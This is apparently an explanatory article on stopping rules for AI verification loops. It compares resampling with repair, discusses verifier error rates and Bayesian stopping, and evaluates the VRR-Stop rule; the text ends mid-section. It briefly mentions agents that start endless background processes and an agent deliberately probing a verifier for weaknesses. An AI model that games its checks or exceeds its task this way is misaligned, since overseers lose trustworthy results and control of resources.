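# Circuit breakers for verification loops: when an AI system should stop retrying and deliver an answer with a disclosed caveat

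## What a verification loop is and why it needs a way to stop

A verification loop is a cycle in which an AI system produces an answer, checks it, and tries again if the check rejects it. Developers build these loops around large language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, because the models often get a task wrong on the first attempt and right on a later one. Without a limit, the loop never ends if the check can never pass, and retries can also make the answer worse. A circuit breaker is a rule that ends the loop when rejections, cost or lack of progress reach a set limit, and each time it does so is called a trip. Whoever writes the rule has to decide when the system should stop and what the user should receive when it does.

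### The parts of the loop

The generator is the part of the system that writes the answer, and the verifier is the part that accepts or rejects it. The verifier returns a verdict, usually with feedback such as an error message, a score or a written criticism. If the verifier accepts the answer, the system delivers it. Otherwise, the system builds a new request, with or without the feedback, and the generator tries again.

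Arimbur (2026), in *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, describes a plain version for programming exercises. The model receives the opening line of a function and a short description of what the function should do, and writes the code. A surrounding program runs that code against the exercise's tests in an isolated environment. If every test passes, the exercise counts as solved. If not, the surrounding program captures the error and sends the model the original problem, the failed code and the error message. In symbols, attempt *i* is

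*cᵢ* = *M*(*p*, *cᵢ₋₁*, *eᵢ₋₁*)

where *M* is the model, *p* the problem, *cᵢ₋₁* the previous program and *eᵢ₋₁* the error it produced. The experiment allows four such rounds after the first attempt and then stops, solved or not.

Two papers made loops like this common. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) had a single model write a draft, criticise it and rewrite it. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) split the work between an actor and an evaluator, and stored the model's written reflections on each failure for the next attempt. Such loops are now ordinary in products. Anthropic's *Getting started with loops* describes the company's model Claude as gathering context, acting, checking its work and repeating if needed.

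Some verifiers are much more reliable than others. Unit tests run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with what was expected. A proof checker such as Isabelle tests whether each step of a formal proof follows from the rules of a logic. A source check opens the page that an answer cites and looks for the claim there. A second model can also act as reviewer, and Anthropic's *Loop engineering* recommends one that starts with fresh context, so that the first model's reasoning does not sway it. Self-critique, in which the model that wrote the answer also judges it, is the easiest check to set up, but the model's approval may mean little. On the maths problems that Madaan and colleagues used, ChatGPT found nothing wrong in 94% of cases, and its accuracy barely changed.

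In *VReAct*, Afoud and Wu (2026) divide these checks into gates, which are written as ordinary program logic, and judges, which are model calls that each answer one question about the work. A gate needs no model calls and always gives the same result on the same input, but it passes any wrong answer whose error its rule doesn't cover. A judge can assess meaning, such as whether a passage supports a conclusion, but it can misread the passage. Many systems use both. In the pipeline of *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), every attempt, including each revision, goes through mechanical checks before a model grades it.

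### Resampling and repair

A system can retry by resampling or by repair. Resampling means writing a new answer without reference to the rejected one. Repair means revising the rejected answer, usually with the verifier's feedback. The revision may fix the answer or damage it.

Comparing the two is hard because a repair loop gives the model extra attempts as well as extra information. In *CAPRI* (2026), an experiment on repairing formal proofs with Isabelle as the verifier, a single request produced 22 valid repairs out of 36, while a loop with up to three further requests and a fresh diagnostic after each failure produced 31. The design does not separate the effect of the diagnostics from the effect of the extra attempts.

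Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, separated the two. The experiment used 378 short Python tasks and three sizes of one model family, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, a rough measure of its size). When a program failed, the model got up to eight retries in one of four forms:

- the original prompt and nothing else, which is resampling;
- the failed program with a bare notice that it was wrong, which served as a placebo;
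- the failed program with the real test output;
- the failed program and test output with an instruction to diagnose the fault in prose first.

In the smallest model, resampling raised the share of solved tasks to 74.9%, while each of the other three forms raised it to 68.8%. Repair with real test output appears to gain 12.2 points over a baseline with no retries, but it falls 6.1 points short of resampling with the same number of retries. At 7 billion parameters, the difference had shrunk to a statistical tie. Verma attributes the loss to anchoring. Models that saw their own failed program wrote a nearly identical one in 33 to 68% of retries, compared with 2 to 14% when they started afresh.

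Arimbur found the opposite for stronger models. With five attempts at each of 164 exercises, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters solved 93.3% by repair and 90.9% by resampling, while the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B solved 76.8% by repair and 79.9% by resampling. Of two models in between, one did better with repair and the other did equally well with both methods. The 70-billion-parameter model's advantage is only four exercises, and the two methods also used different amounts of randomness in generating text, so the error messages may not explain the whole difference.

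The two results are reasonably consistent. In Verma's data, looking back did the most harm where the model's first attempts were worst, as one would expect if the harm comes from building on a bad draft. But both comparisons used short exercises and models far smaller than the leading systems of 2026, so they are better evidence for the direction of the trend than for any particular model size at which repair begins to help.

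Either kind of retry can also lose a correct answer that the verifier wrongly rejected, because resampling discards the answer and repair edits it. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026) warn in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* that when the verifier and the repairing model both make mistakes, the verifier's acceptances can keep rising while the true quality of the work falls.

### Loops with no limit

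The simplest reason to add a stopping rule is that some loops have none. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a tool that searches source code, without running it, for cycles of model calls with no effective limit. They applied it to 6,549 projects that use language models as agents, which choose and carry out a series of steps on their own. Manual review confirmed 68 unbounded loops in 47 projects. The largest group, 17 loops, retried after a failure or rejection. In one project, a planning component asks a model for a plan, discards any plan that it cannot parse or that fails a later check, and repeats the request with no attempt cap, time limit or budget.

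Forty-seven projects make up less than 1% of the sample. The true share is probably higher, because the tool covers only Python code written for eight frameworks and misses some cases within those. However, the study found code that could run forever and did not show that any of it had.

Afoud and Wu saw this in a small pilot that gave agents built on an 8-billion-parameter model five questions, each requiring several searches. Agents with no checks never finished. All ten runs hit the cap when steps were limited to 12, and with the cap removed, all ten kept calling the same tool until they reached the provider's token limit. A version with gates answered four of the five questions and declined the fifth, with identical results on a second pass. That version also had a guard against repeating an action, which alone may explain why it stopped. Still, the pilot shows that a loop with no way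 to decline runs until something outside ends it, and the caller doesn't learn why.

### The software circuit breaker

The term "circuit breaker" is borrowed from the electrical device, and Michael Nygard's book *Release It!* popularised it in software engineering. Martin Fowler, a writer on software design, gives the standard short account in *Circuit Breaker* (2014). Programs often call other programs across a network, and these calls can fail or hang. If many callers wait on a program that has stopped responding, they tie up their own resources, and the failure spreads from system to system. The remedy is to wrap the call in an object that counts failures and has three states.

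While the breaker is closed, calls go through. Each failure adds one to the count, and each success resets it to zero. When the count reaches a threshold (five in Fowler's sample code), the breaker opens and immediately returns an error for every call, without contacting the supplier. After a waiting period, it becomes half-open and lets one trial call through. If that call succeeds, the breaker closes, and if it fails, the wait starts again. Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker Pattern* explains that the wait gives the failing system time to recover.

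The arc42 entry *circuit breaker*, part of a reference work on software quality, recommends retries for brief faults and a circuit breaker for persistent outages. Fowler adds that callers still need a plan for what to do after the breaker trips. A shop might queue a card payment for later, or a page might show slightly old data if that is good enough.

Most of the circuit breaker pattern carries over to verification loops, including the failure count, the threshold, the distinction between temporary and persistent faults, and the need for a fallback. The counter is simpler because the loop ends at the first accepted answer, so the count never has to reset after a success. The most basic breaker is therefore a cap on attempts.

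The deeper difference lies in what the breaker counts. The original protects a failing service from more calls, and a timeout is a failure whatever caused it, since the caller got no reply. In a verification loop the breaker ends a cycle whose verdict may itself be wrong. Five rejections may mean five bad answers, or one good answer and a bad check. An open software breaker can safely return an error, because there is no result to lose; a verification loop that does the same may be discarding a correct answer. (The term "circuit breakers" also names an unrelated method from 2024 that alters a model's internal representations.)

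### A right answer that never passes

In this invented example, someone asks an assistant when a certain bridge opened and what it cost. The assistant correctly replies that it opened in 1931 and cost 4.2 million dollars. Its verifier accepts a figure only if it can open a page that contains that figure. The verifier finds the year on the city's website, but the only page with the cost is in a digital archive that is offline.

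The verifier rejects the answer. The assistant tries repair, rewording the sentence about the cost and giving a fuller reference, and the verifier rejects that too. The assistant then tries resampling, which produces the same two figures in different words, and the verifier rejects them again. Nothing the generator writes can bring the archive back online. This is a false rejection, the rejection of a correct answer, even though the check worked as its designer intended. The check found that a page would not open but did not test whether the cost was right.

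An ordinary software circuit breaker around the archive would save the server some traffic, and in its half-open state it would detect when the archive was available again. Until then, the verifier would keep rejecting the answer because a page was missing.

Real verifiers fail in much the same way. *VerifierBench* (2026) examined checking programs written by language models. One program, by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, required a tool result to be structured data. In the nine correct test cases the result was a bare user ID, so the program rejected all nine before checking the order itself. Programs by two other models handled the same input and judged all nine correctly. In the pilot by Afoud and Wu, a model judge rejected all five plans it was given, typically objecting that the plan did not guarantee that one thing was the same as another. No plan can guarantee what a search will return, so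 rewriting the plans could not have met the objection. The system got past it only because its designers had allowed it to drop the plan and attempt the question directly. These cases don't show how often such failures occur, but they do show that a verifier can reject answers repeatedly for reasons that have nothing to do with the answers.

### Four possible endings

With the archive offline, the bridge question can end in four ways. The system might first escalate the decision to a person or a more capable checker, but if neither is available, the same four outcomes remain.

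The system can keep trying, which works if the archive comes back within minutes. Otherwise, each round costs money and takes time until a provider's limit or an impatient user stops it. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) found that agents with access to email, chat and files readily started background processes with no end condition in response to harmless requests.

Under a hard block, the system withholds its answer unless the verifier accepts it. Afoud and Wu favour this policy. When their design reaches its limit on rejections, it returns a refusal that names the level of checking that failed, never a degraded answer. Other software can therefore rely on any answer the system delivers. But the person asking about the bridge loses both the correct cost and the opening year, which had passed its check. The bridge question also has no earlier version to restore, unlike the pipeline in *LLM-as-a-Judge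 Is Not an Oracle*, which revises an existing prompt and can restore the last working version after three failed attempts.

The system can deliver its answer without a caveat, as the basic algorithm of Madaan and colleagues does. The algorithm returns the latest draft whether it stopped because of the model's own feedback or because it reached the round limit, and the output doesn't show which happened. In the bridge example, the reader gets two correct figures and no sign that one went unchecked. That does no harm this time, but the same rule would also deliver a wrong cost without warning.

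The system can also deliver the answer with a disclosed caveat, which states what it did not verify and why. The assistant would give both figures and add that it could not confirm the cost because the archive that holds the record was offline. The reader still gets the correct answer and knows which figure to check later. To write that caveat, the system needs to know which figure failed verification and why, and a verifier that returns only "rejected" doesn't provide that information.

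## What repeated rejections tell the system

The verifier in the bridge example returned "rejected" because a web page would not open. It would have returned the same word if the page had given a different cost or if the assistant had left the cost out. Each case needs a different next step, and a system that receives only the word "rejected" cannot determine which one to take.

### Three verdicts behind one word

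A rejection can mean that the verifier found evidence that contradicts the answer, such as a city record that puts the bridge's cost at 3.8 million dollars. It can also mean that the answer is incomplete because it lacks something the task asked for, or that the verifier could not check the answer, perhaps because a page was offline or a test crashed before it ran the program.

A verifier may reject an answer because it found a contradiction, because the answer is incomplete, or because it could not check the answer. Only a contradiction is evidence that the answer's claims are wrong. The generator can replace a contradicted answer or add what is missing from an incomplete one. If the verifier could not check the answer, a new draft won't help, so the system has to wait, find another check, or deliver the answer with a caveat.

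Some systems already distinguish these cases. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a web-search agent with a fixed allowance of searches and page visits. When the agent proposes an answer, a model marks each condition in the question as satisfied, contradicted or unverifiable. After a contradiction, the agent drops that line of search and starts another. If several conditions are unverifiable, the lead looks promising and enough of the allowance remains, the agent continues with the same line. That suits a search agent, since the next page may hold the missing fact. With the bridge's archive offline, though, the same rule could keep the agent searching until the allowance ran low, because "unverifiable" covers both facts that nobody has looked up yet and facts that no available page contains.

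A check can also report a contradiction when it has only found a gap in its own rules. *What Does an Ontology Catch?* (Orzechowski, Tawfiq and Kosciolek, 2026) studies agents that answer questions by writing database queries. An automatic check compares each query with the database's ontology, a formal description of the kinds of things in the database and how they can relate. The check returns one of four verdicts: pass, flag (the only verdict that triggers a retry), unknown (the evidence is unavailable) or not applicable (the ontology has no relevant rule).

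One of their invented examples is a query for the population of Dublin. The data contains populations, but the ontology doesn't declare that property, so the check flags a correct query. In a blind audit of a sample of false alarms, most came from undeclared terms. Most of the rest arose because the check treated a missing statement as a violation, although the ontology's language does not. The check could return "unknown", but its rules for doing so were too narrow to cover these cases.

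### Two error rates

The false rejection rate is the share of correct answers that a verifier rejects, and the false acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Wu and colleagues combine them into a single measure of how well a verifier separates right from wrong, known in statistics as Youden's *J*:

*J* = 1 − false acceptance rate − false rejection rate

A perfect verifier has a *J* of 1. A verifier that accepts a random 90% of answers has a false acceptance rate of 90% and a false rejection rate of 10%, so its *J* is 0. Even repeated rejections from it give no information about whether an answer is correct.

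Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, measured both rates for language-model judges. The judges assessed a 70-billion-parameter Llama model's answers to 500 competition maths problems, with each call going to one of eight judges at random. The table compares these results with those for the ontology check on UniProt, a public protein database. The values of *J* are calculated here from the published rates.

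| Verifier | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge call (Iyengar) | 6.9% | 50.7% | 0.42 |
| Majority of nine judge calls (Iyengar) | 4.5% | 53.4% | 0.42 |
| Ontology check, planted errors (Orzechowski and colleagues) | 15.0% | 39.9% | 0.45 |
| Ontology check, real agent answers (Orzechowski and colleagues) | 16.8% | 81.1% | 0.02 |

*J* doesn't show whether a verifier's rejections or its acceptances are more reliable. A single judge call rejects a wrong answer about seven times as often as a right one, so a rejection is useful evidence that the answer is wrong. It accepts a right answer less than twice as often as a wrong one, so an acceptance is much weaker evidence that the answer is right. Another verifier could have the same *J* with the pattern reversed, and the system should then trust its acceptances more than its rejections.

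The bottom two rows show how much a figure can depend on the test material. The ontology check did reasonably well on errors that researchers planted in correct queries. On real answers from seven models it was close to useless, flagging 18.9% of the wrong ones and 16.8% of the right ones. Most of the planted errors made a query return nothing, whereas almost all the agents' real mistakes returned plausible results. A developer who measures a verifier on artificial mistakes may therefore overestimate its *J*.

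Asking the same question again may not help either. Nine judge calls gave almost the same *J* as one because the judges tended to make the same mistakes. For a third of the 11,015 wrong answers, at least six of the eight judges accepted the answer. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the majority vote did help, cutting the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and slightly raising the acceptance of right ones. Iyengar derives the condition that separates the two cases. With many attempts, repeated checking lowers the share of accepted answers that are right if it multiplies false acceptances by a larger factor than true acceptances.

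This matters for any system that treats each verdict as new evidence. Wu and colleagues do this in their model by assuming that repeated checks of a plan are independent given its true quality. They acknowledge that the checks may be correlated and that a verifier may err more on some plans than on others.

### Correct work that verifiers reject

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real software issues in which a set of tests decides whether a model's fix is correct. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI benchmarks, OpenAI audited 138 of these issues that models often failed to solve. The audit, released in February 2026, found that at least 59.4% of them (82 issues, or 16% of the benchmark) had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. The rate among the other 362 may be much lower, since flawed tests are one reason models keep failing an issue. A flawed test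 may also still accept some correct solutions.

Some checks appear to reject everything. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) reports an example from MBPP+, a collection of short Python exercises that adds extended tests to an older set. On 28 exercises, every program that passed the original tests failed the extended ones, whichever model had written it. The main cause was a bug that raised an error on large numbers when comparing a program's output with the expected output. The researchers removed those exercises, which were about 7% of the 378 in the collection.

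Stroebl and colleagues' list of excluded exercises suggests that a verifier sometimes does reject every correct answer, at least when it uses programmed tests. In the body of the paper, however, they call it unclear whether this happens in practice. Discussing proof checkers there, they treat false rejections as a lesser problem because the system can keep sampling until the verifier accepts a correct answer, but they concede that this fails if the verifier rejects every correct answer.

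False rejections also reduce the number of problems solved when the system has only one attempt. Iyengar tested this on SWE-bench Verified with a language model that estimates whether a proposed fix is correct. An agent that submitted its only fix unchecked resolved 32.5% of issues. When the agent withheld fixes that scored below 0.5, the figure fell to 25.1%, so the verifier had blocked nearly a quarter of the correct fixes. The comparison counted submitting nothing as a failure, so the verifier got no credit for blocking wrong fixes. Whether that is fair depends on how much harm a wrong fix would do.

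### When the check may be impossible to pass

A system that has seen several rejections can estimate the chance that no answer will ever pass. Suppose that 5% of tasks have a check that nothing can pass, and that on the other 95% each attempt has a 60% chance of passing. An unpassable check produces *k* rejections in a row every time. A passable one does so with probability 0.4*ᵏ*. By Bayes' rule, which updates a starting estimate in the light of new evidence, the chance that the check is unpassable after *k* rejections is

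0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.4*ᵏ*)

The chance that the check cannot be passed is 12% after one rejection, 25% after two, 45% after three, 67% after four and 84% after five. So a single rejection is little cause for concern, but after four the check probably cannot be passed. These figures also depend on the starting estimate. If only 1% of checks are unpassable, the chance after five rejections is 50%.

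The calculation assumes that attempts are independent, so one failure on a passable task doesn't change the odds that the next attempt will pass. Real attempts are correlated, which makes each further rejection less informative. The table varies only the correlation between attempts, keeping the 5% starting estimate and the 60% average pass rate. In the middle row, half of the passable tasks are easy, with a 95% chance of passing per attempt, and half are difficult, with a 25% chance.

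| Chance that the check is unpassable after | 1 rejection | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every passable task has a 60% pass chance | 12% | 25% | 45% | 67% | 84% |
| Pass chances of 95% and 25%, half the tasks each | 12% | 16% | 20% | 25% | 31% |
| Each retry repeats the first answer | 12% | 12% | 12% | 12% | 12% |

In the middle row, a run of rejections mostly shows that the task is difficult. In the bottom row, the retries add nothing, because the system has in effect made only one attempt. Repair can come close to this bottom-row case when the model anchors on its failed draft, as in Verma's experiment.

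Measurements look more like the middle row than the top one. Iyengar reports that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model solved 128 maths problems an average of 27% of the time. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would produce at least one correct answer 96% of the time. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems.

Those 44 problems also show a limit of the calculation. Rejections look the same whether the check is broken or the task is beyond the generator, and the formula counts both cases as "no answer will pass". Trying a different model only partly helps to tell them apart, because models tend to fail on the same problems. The per-problem success rates of the Llama model and Google's Gemma 7B had a correlation of 0.80. On SWE-bench Verified, 175 submitted systems all failed on the same 26 of the 500 issues. Some of these issues may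 be very hard and others may have broken tests, but the number of failures doesn't show which.

Testing the verifier is a better way to find out whether it or the generator is at fault. If the developer has a known correct answer, the system can submit it, and a rejection then suggests a faulty verifier. Most live tasks have no such answer, but the reasons for the rejections can be nearly as useful. Five rejections because a page will not open provide almost no evidence about the generator. If each of the five instead identifies a different wrong output, there is almost no reason to doubt the verifier. Keeping the three verdicts separate helps because a "could not be checked" verdict can locate the fault after one attempt, when the formula would still be inconclusive after three or four.

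### What an eventual acceptance is worth

The opposite danger is that, with enough attempts, a wrong answer will get past the verifier. If a verifier accepts 5% of wrong answers, the chance that it accepts at least one of ten independent wrong answers is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Correlation between the answers reduces this risk, because ten copies of one wrong answer will tend to get the same verdict. An agent that deliberately searches for a weakness in the verifier increases the risk.

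Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, worked out how far a loop can trust an answer that finally passes. They consider one question and a verifier that gives each answer a score. The loop resamples until an answer reaches a chosen threshold, and then delivers it. Let π be the share of the generator's answers that are right, *T* the share of right answers that the verifier accepts and *F* the false acceptance rate. Then

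chance that the delivered answer is right = *T*π / (*T*π + *F*(1 − π))

average number of attempts = 1 / (*T*π + *F*(1 − π))

On a single question, with a fixed generator and verifier, an answer that passes on the tenth attempt is as likely to be right as one that passes on the first, because the formula for accuracy does not include the number of earlier rejections.

A stricter threshold usually lowers both *T* and *F*. Plotting *T* against *F* for every possible threshold gives the verifier's ROC curve. If this curve is concave, meaning that its slope never increases from left to right, a stricter threshold never makes the delivered answers less accurate, although the loop takes longer. More rejections can therefore accompany better answers when the cause is a stricter threshold. Five rejections deserve attention if the verifier normally accepts the first draft, but not if it normally rejects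 90% of drafts.

A stricter threshold can raise the accuracy of accepted answers only up to a limit, unless some right answers score higher than every wrong one. The limit depends on the slope of the ROC curve at its lower left end, which is the share of right answers accepted divided by the share of wrong answers accepted when only the very highest scores pass. If that ratio is 10 and the generator is right 5% of the time, accuracy levels off at 34%, no matter how many attempts the system makes.

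Early gains from retrying do not show where this ceiling is. Dorner and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions about the curve, any accuracy measured at low budgets is compatible with eventual accuracy of either 0% or 100%, because accuracy under lenient thresholds depends on one end of the curve and accuracy under strict thresholds depends on the other.

They tested the theory with models from the Qwen3 and Llama families. For a small set of school maths questions, they sampled 1,000 answers to each question and had other models score them. The measured accuracies closely followed the formula. They then ran whole test sets, using a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters to write up to 25 answers per question. On the school maths set, verifiers with 4 and 32 billion parameters led to the same accuracy when the system made few attempts, but to different accuracies when it made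 more. A developer who compared the two verifiers on only a couple of retries would have seen no reason to pay for the larger one.

### Why a late pass is weaker evidence

Earlier rejections matter a good deal in practice because the difficulty of a task is rarely known. They do not matter on a single question of known difficulty. Suppose 70% of tasks are easy and 30% are hard. The generator gets 80% of its answers right on easy tasks and 5% on hard ones. The verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones on both kinds of task.

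An attempt passes 74% of the time on an easy task (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1) but only 14% on a hard one (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1). Easy tasks therefore leave the loop quickly, and the tasks that remain after a few rejections are mostly hard.

| Rejections before the pass | Chance that the task is hard, before the next attempt | Chance that the accepted answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 92% |
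| 1 | 59% | 84% |
| 2 | 82% | 67% |
| 3 | 94% | 49% |

An answer that passes on the first attempt is right 92% of the time, but one that passes after three rejections is right 49% of the time, even though the verifier and its error rates have not changed. With further rejections, the figure falls towards 32%, the accuracy of accepted answers on hard tasks. These figures are for resampling. Repairing a rejected answer could also damage one that was right.

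Stroebl and colleagues built a model of this kind and set its values from one Llama model's results on HumanEval+, a set of Python exercises with extended tests. In their model, 58% of tasks are easy and 42% are hard, and a program is correct 87% of the time on easy tasks and 13% of the time on hard ones. The verifier accepts every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. By their formulas, an accepted program is correct 84% of the time if it came from the first attempt, 58% if it came from the second and 42% if it came from the third.

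They also measured the effect directly. They used the original, rather thin tests of HumanEval and MBPP as the verifier, and the extended tests to check whether a program was really correct. For one exercise, which asks for the positive numbers in a list, a program that turned every number into an integer passed the original tests because those used only integers. The researchers generated at least 200 programs per exercise and model on HumanEval+, and 50 on MBPP+. The share of accepted programs that were wrong grew with the number of attempts.

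To find the best cap on attempts, the researchers gave a correct accepted program a score of 1 and subtracted a penalty for a wrong one. An exercise on which no program passed scored 0, and the score ignored the amount of computation used. With a penalty of 4, the best cap was five attempts or fewer for all four models they compared from the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families. With a high enough penalty, the best choice was not to attempt the task. As attempts increased, the share of wrong programs among those accepted rose steeply for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model but only slightly for the Code Llama models, and the researchers could not explain the difference.

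The same experiments show that a weak model cannot catch up with a strong one through resampling, however many attempts it gets, if its accepted answers are right less often than the strong model's first attempts. Several models in the study fell short of a single attempt by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, for this reason.

Iyengar measured the share of wrong answers that pass, while Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of passing answers that are wrong, so their results can rank models in opposite orders. In Iyengar's results on HumanEval+, the original tests accepted 1.5% of wrong programs from the weak model Vicuna 7B and 31% of those from GPT-4o. Suppose a weak model is right 20% of the time and 2% of its wrong answers pass, while a strong model is right 90% of the time and 30% of its wrong answers pass. If every right answer also passes, 7% of the weak model's accepted answers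 are wrong, compared with 3% of the strong model's, because the strong model makes far fewer mistakes. The verifier's error rates change with the generator, so a developer who switches to a better generator has to measure them again.

These numbers may not apply to other systems because the coding exercises are short, the models are several generations old, and much of the effect came from exercises with poor tests. The invented example also assumes that the verifier has the same error rates on every task. In Iyengar's data, the judges' accuracy varied with task difficulty, and the model that scored software fixes was more lenient on easy issues. A verifier that is stricter on hard tasks would let fewer wrong answers through late in the loop, so a late pass would be stronger evidence of a correct answer than the table suggests.

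A loop that stops at the first acceptance normally treats an answer that passed on the fourth attempt the same as one that passed on the first, and attaches a caveat only when no answer passed. If the verifier often accepts wrong answers and the tasks vary widely in difficulty, an answer that passed late may need a caveat too. The system can identify late passes only if it records the number of rejections along with the final verdict.

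## When another retry stops helping

A retry can fix a wrong answer or break a right one, and the system usually doesn't know whether its current answer is right. Whether to try again depends on how likely the answer is to be right already, how often a repair fixes a wrong answer, and how often it breaks a right one. Wu and colleagues combine these three numbers into a stopping rule called VRR-Stop, after the "verify-repair-repeat" loop it controls.

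### The break-even point

Let *b* be the chance that the current answer is right, α the chance that a repair turns a wrong answer into a right one, and β the chance that it turns a right answer into a wrong one. The answer is wrong with probability 1 − *b*, so a repair gains (1 − *b*)α on average from fixes. It loses *b*β from damage. The change in the chance of a right answer is therefore

gain = (1 − *b*)α − *b*β

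The gain shrinks as *b* rises and reaches zero at the boundary

*b*\* = α / (α + β)

The system should repair when *b* is below the boundary and stop otherwise. If α is 0.3 and β is 0.1, the boundary is 0.75. At *b* = 0.5, one more repair raises the chance of a right answer by 10 percentage points (0.15 − 0.05). At *b* = 0.9, it lowers the chance by 6 points (0.03 − 0.09).

If a loop repairs every answer, whatever the verdict, its accuracy moves towards the same boundary. With these values, a generator that starts at 50% right would reach 60%, 66% and 70% after one, two and three repairs, while one that starts at 90% would fall to 84%, 80% and 78%. Repair rounds can therefore lower a good generator's accuracy, even when a repair is three times as likely to fix a wrong answer as to damage a right one.

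Repairs also take time and money. Wu and colleagues account for this with a minimum gain τ, which lowers the boundary to (α − τ) / (α + β). If a repair must add at least 5 percentage points to be worthwhile, the boundary in the example drops from 0.75 to 0.625.

The verifier's error rates do not appear in the boundary, but the system needs them to estimate *b*. In VRR-Stop, the system runs the verifier on the same answer several times and updates *b* by Bayes' rule after each vote. If the verifier accepts 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, each acceptance doubles the odds that the answer is right (0.8 / 0.4), and each rejection divides them by three (0.2 / 0.6). The table starts from *b* = 0.5 and uses eight votes, with α and β as before.

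| Acceptances out of 8 | *b* after the votes | Gain from one more repair | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16% | +23 points | repair |
| 5 | 54% | +8 points | repair |
| 6 | 88% | −5 points | stop |
| 7 | 98% | −9 points | stop |

Three acceptances out of five votes are not enough to stop here. They would be enough if 90% of the generator's first answers were right, because *b* would start at 90% and end at 91%. After a repair, the system sets *b* to (1 − β)*b* + α(1 − *b*) and collects new votes. For the answer with five acceptances, *b* would start the next round at 63%.

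This arithmetic treats the eight votes as independent. If their errors are correlated, as they were among Iyengar's judges, *b* moves further than the evidence justifies.

### Tests of the rule

Wu and colleagues tested VRR-Stop mainly on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that wrote, judged and repaired the answers. In their stress setting, they changed a number or a condition in the copy of the problem that the repairer read, while the verifier and the final grading used the original.

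In one problem, a charge applied every 10 minutes over 150 minutes. The first answer, 75 dollars, was correct, but only four of the eight votes accepted it. The repairer's copy of the problem gave the interval as 17 minutes, so the repairer competently solved the wrong problem and answered 40 dollars. Six of the eight votes accepted that answer, and the loop delivered it.

The table gives the results over 500 problems. Majority stopping ends the loop when more than half the votes accept, and confidence stopping requires at least 85%.

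| Policy | Final answers right | Average repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Never repair | 70.0% | 0 |
| Majority stopping | 69.0% | 0.92 |
| Confidence stopping | 56.2% | 1.92 |
| One repair, always | 24.6% | 1 |
| Five repairs, always | 11.6% | 5 |
| VRR-Stop | 72.2% | 0.72 |

VRR-Stop beat five compulsory repairs by 60.6 points, but repairing every answer five times from a corrupted problem is a very weak baseline. It beat never repairing by 2.2 points (95% confidence interval −0.4 to +4.8), so the experiment shows no clear benefit from a repair loop in this setting. Confidence stopping did worse than majority stopping because its stricter threshold sent more correct answers to the repairer.

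The other settings show how much the results depend on the repairer. In the next table, "altered" marks the runs that the paper labels as having a changed problem statement. MATH-500 is a set of competition problems, and BFCL tests whether a model calls software tools correctly. VRR-Guard is a fallback for unreliable verifiers. All figures are percentages.

| Setting | Boundary *b*\* | Never repair | Five repairs | VRR-Stop | VRR-Guard |
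|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen 3B | 95 | 74.0 | 87.5 | 84.5 | 81.0 |
| GSM8K altered, Qwen 3B | 29 | 70.0 | 11.6 | 72.2 | 74.2 |
| GSM8K altered, Qwen 7B | 0 | 87.5 | 7.5 | 87.5 | 87.5 |
| GSM8K altered, Mistral 7B | 2 | 50.7 | 4.7 | 46.3 | 48.7 |
| GSM8K altered, Llama 3 8B | 5 | 80.3 | 5.7 | 22.3 | 79.3 |
| MATH-500, Qwen Math 7B | 3 | 79.8 | 15.0 | 79.8 | 79.6 |
| BFCL single call, Qwen 7B | 19 | 81.2 | 37.2 | 78.2 | 81.0 |

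In the unaltered GSM8K run, repairs fixed 42% of wrong answers and damaged only 2% of right ones. Always making five repairs scored 3 points higher than VRR-Stop in that run, because VRR-Stop sometimes stopped while repair was still helping. In the other six settings, repairs damaged between 62% and 94% of right answers.

A much simpler policy would have done better overall on these figures. VRR-Stop already needs up to 300 labelled pairs of answers, before and after repair, to estimate α and β. A developer with those pairs can always repair if the share of first answers that are right is below the boundary, and never repair if it is above. That policy would repair only in the first row, and it would match or beat VRR-Stop in six of the seven settings and trail by the same 2.2 points in the seventh. Per-answer voting may help more when the boundary is close to the generator's accuracy, so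 that some answers need a repair and others don't, but none of these settings tests that case well.

A bad repairer still lowered accuracy when paired with a better verifier. When Wu and colleagues used a specialised scoring model with a *J* of 0.805 on GSM8K, five compulsory repairs cut accuracy from 72.7% to 9.7%. Even the stopping rule given the true error rates ended at 66.3%, which was lower than making no repairs.

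All the models had 8 billion parameters or fewer and came from families about two years old when the paper appeared. The altered problems also make heavy damage likely by design. A deployed repairer might misread its task in a similar way, for example after software shortens a long conversation, but the study doesn't measure how often that happens. Although the study gives good evidence that repair can do great harm, it tells us little about how often this occurs in current products.

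### When the verifier carries almost no information

The Llama run is the clearest failure of VRR-Stop. With no repairs, 80.3% of answers would have been right, but only 22.3% were right under VRR-Stop. The verifier accepted 39% of right answers and 36% of wrong ones, so its *J* was only 0.03.

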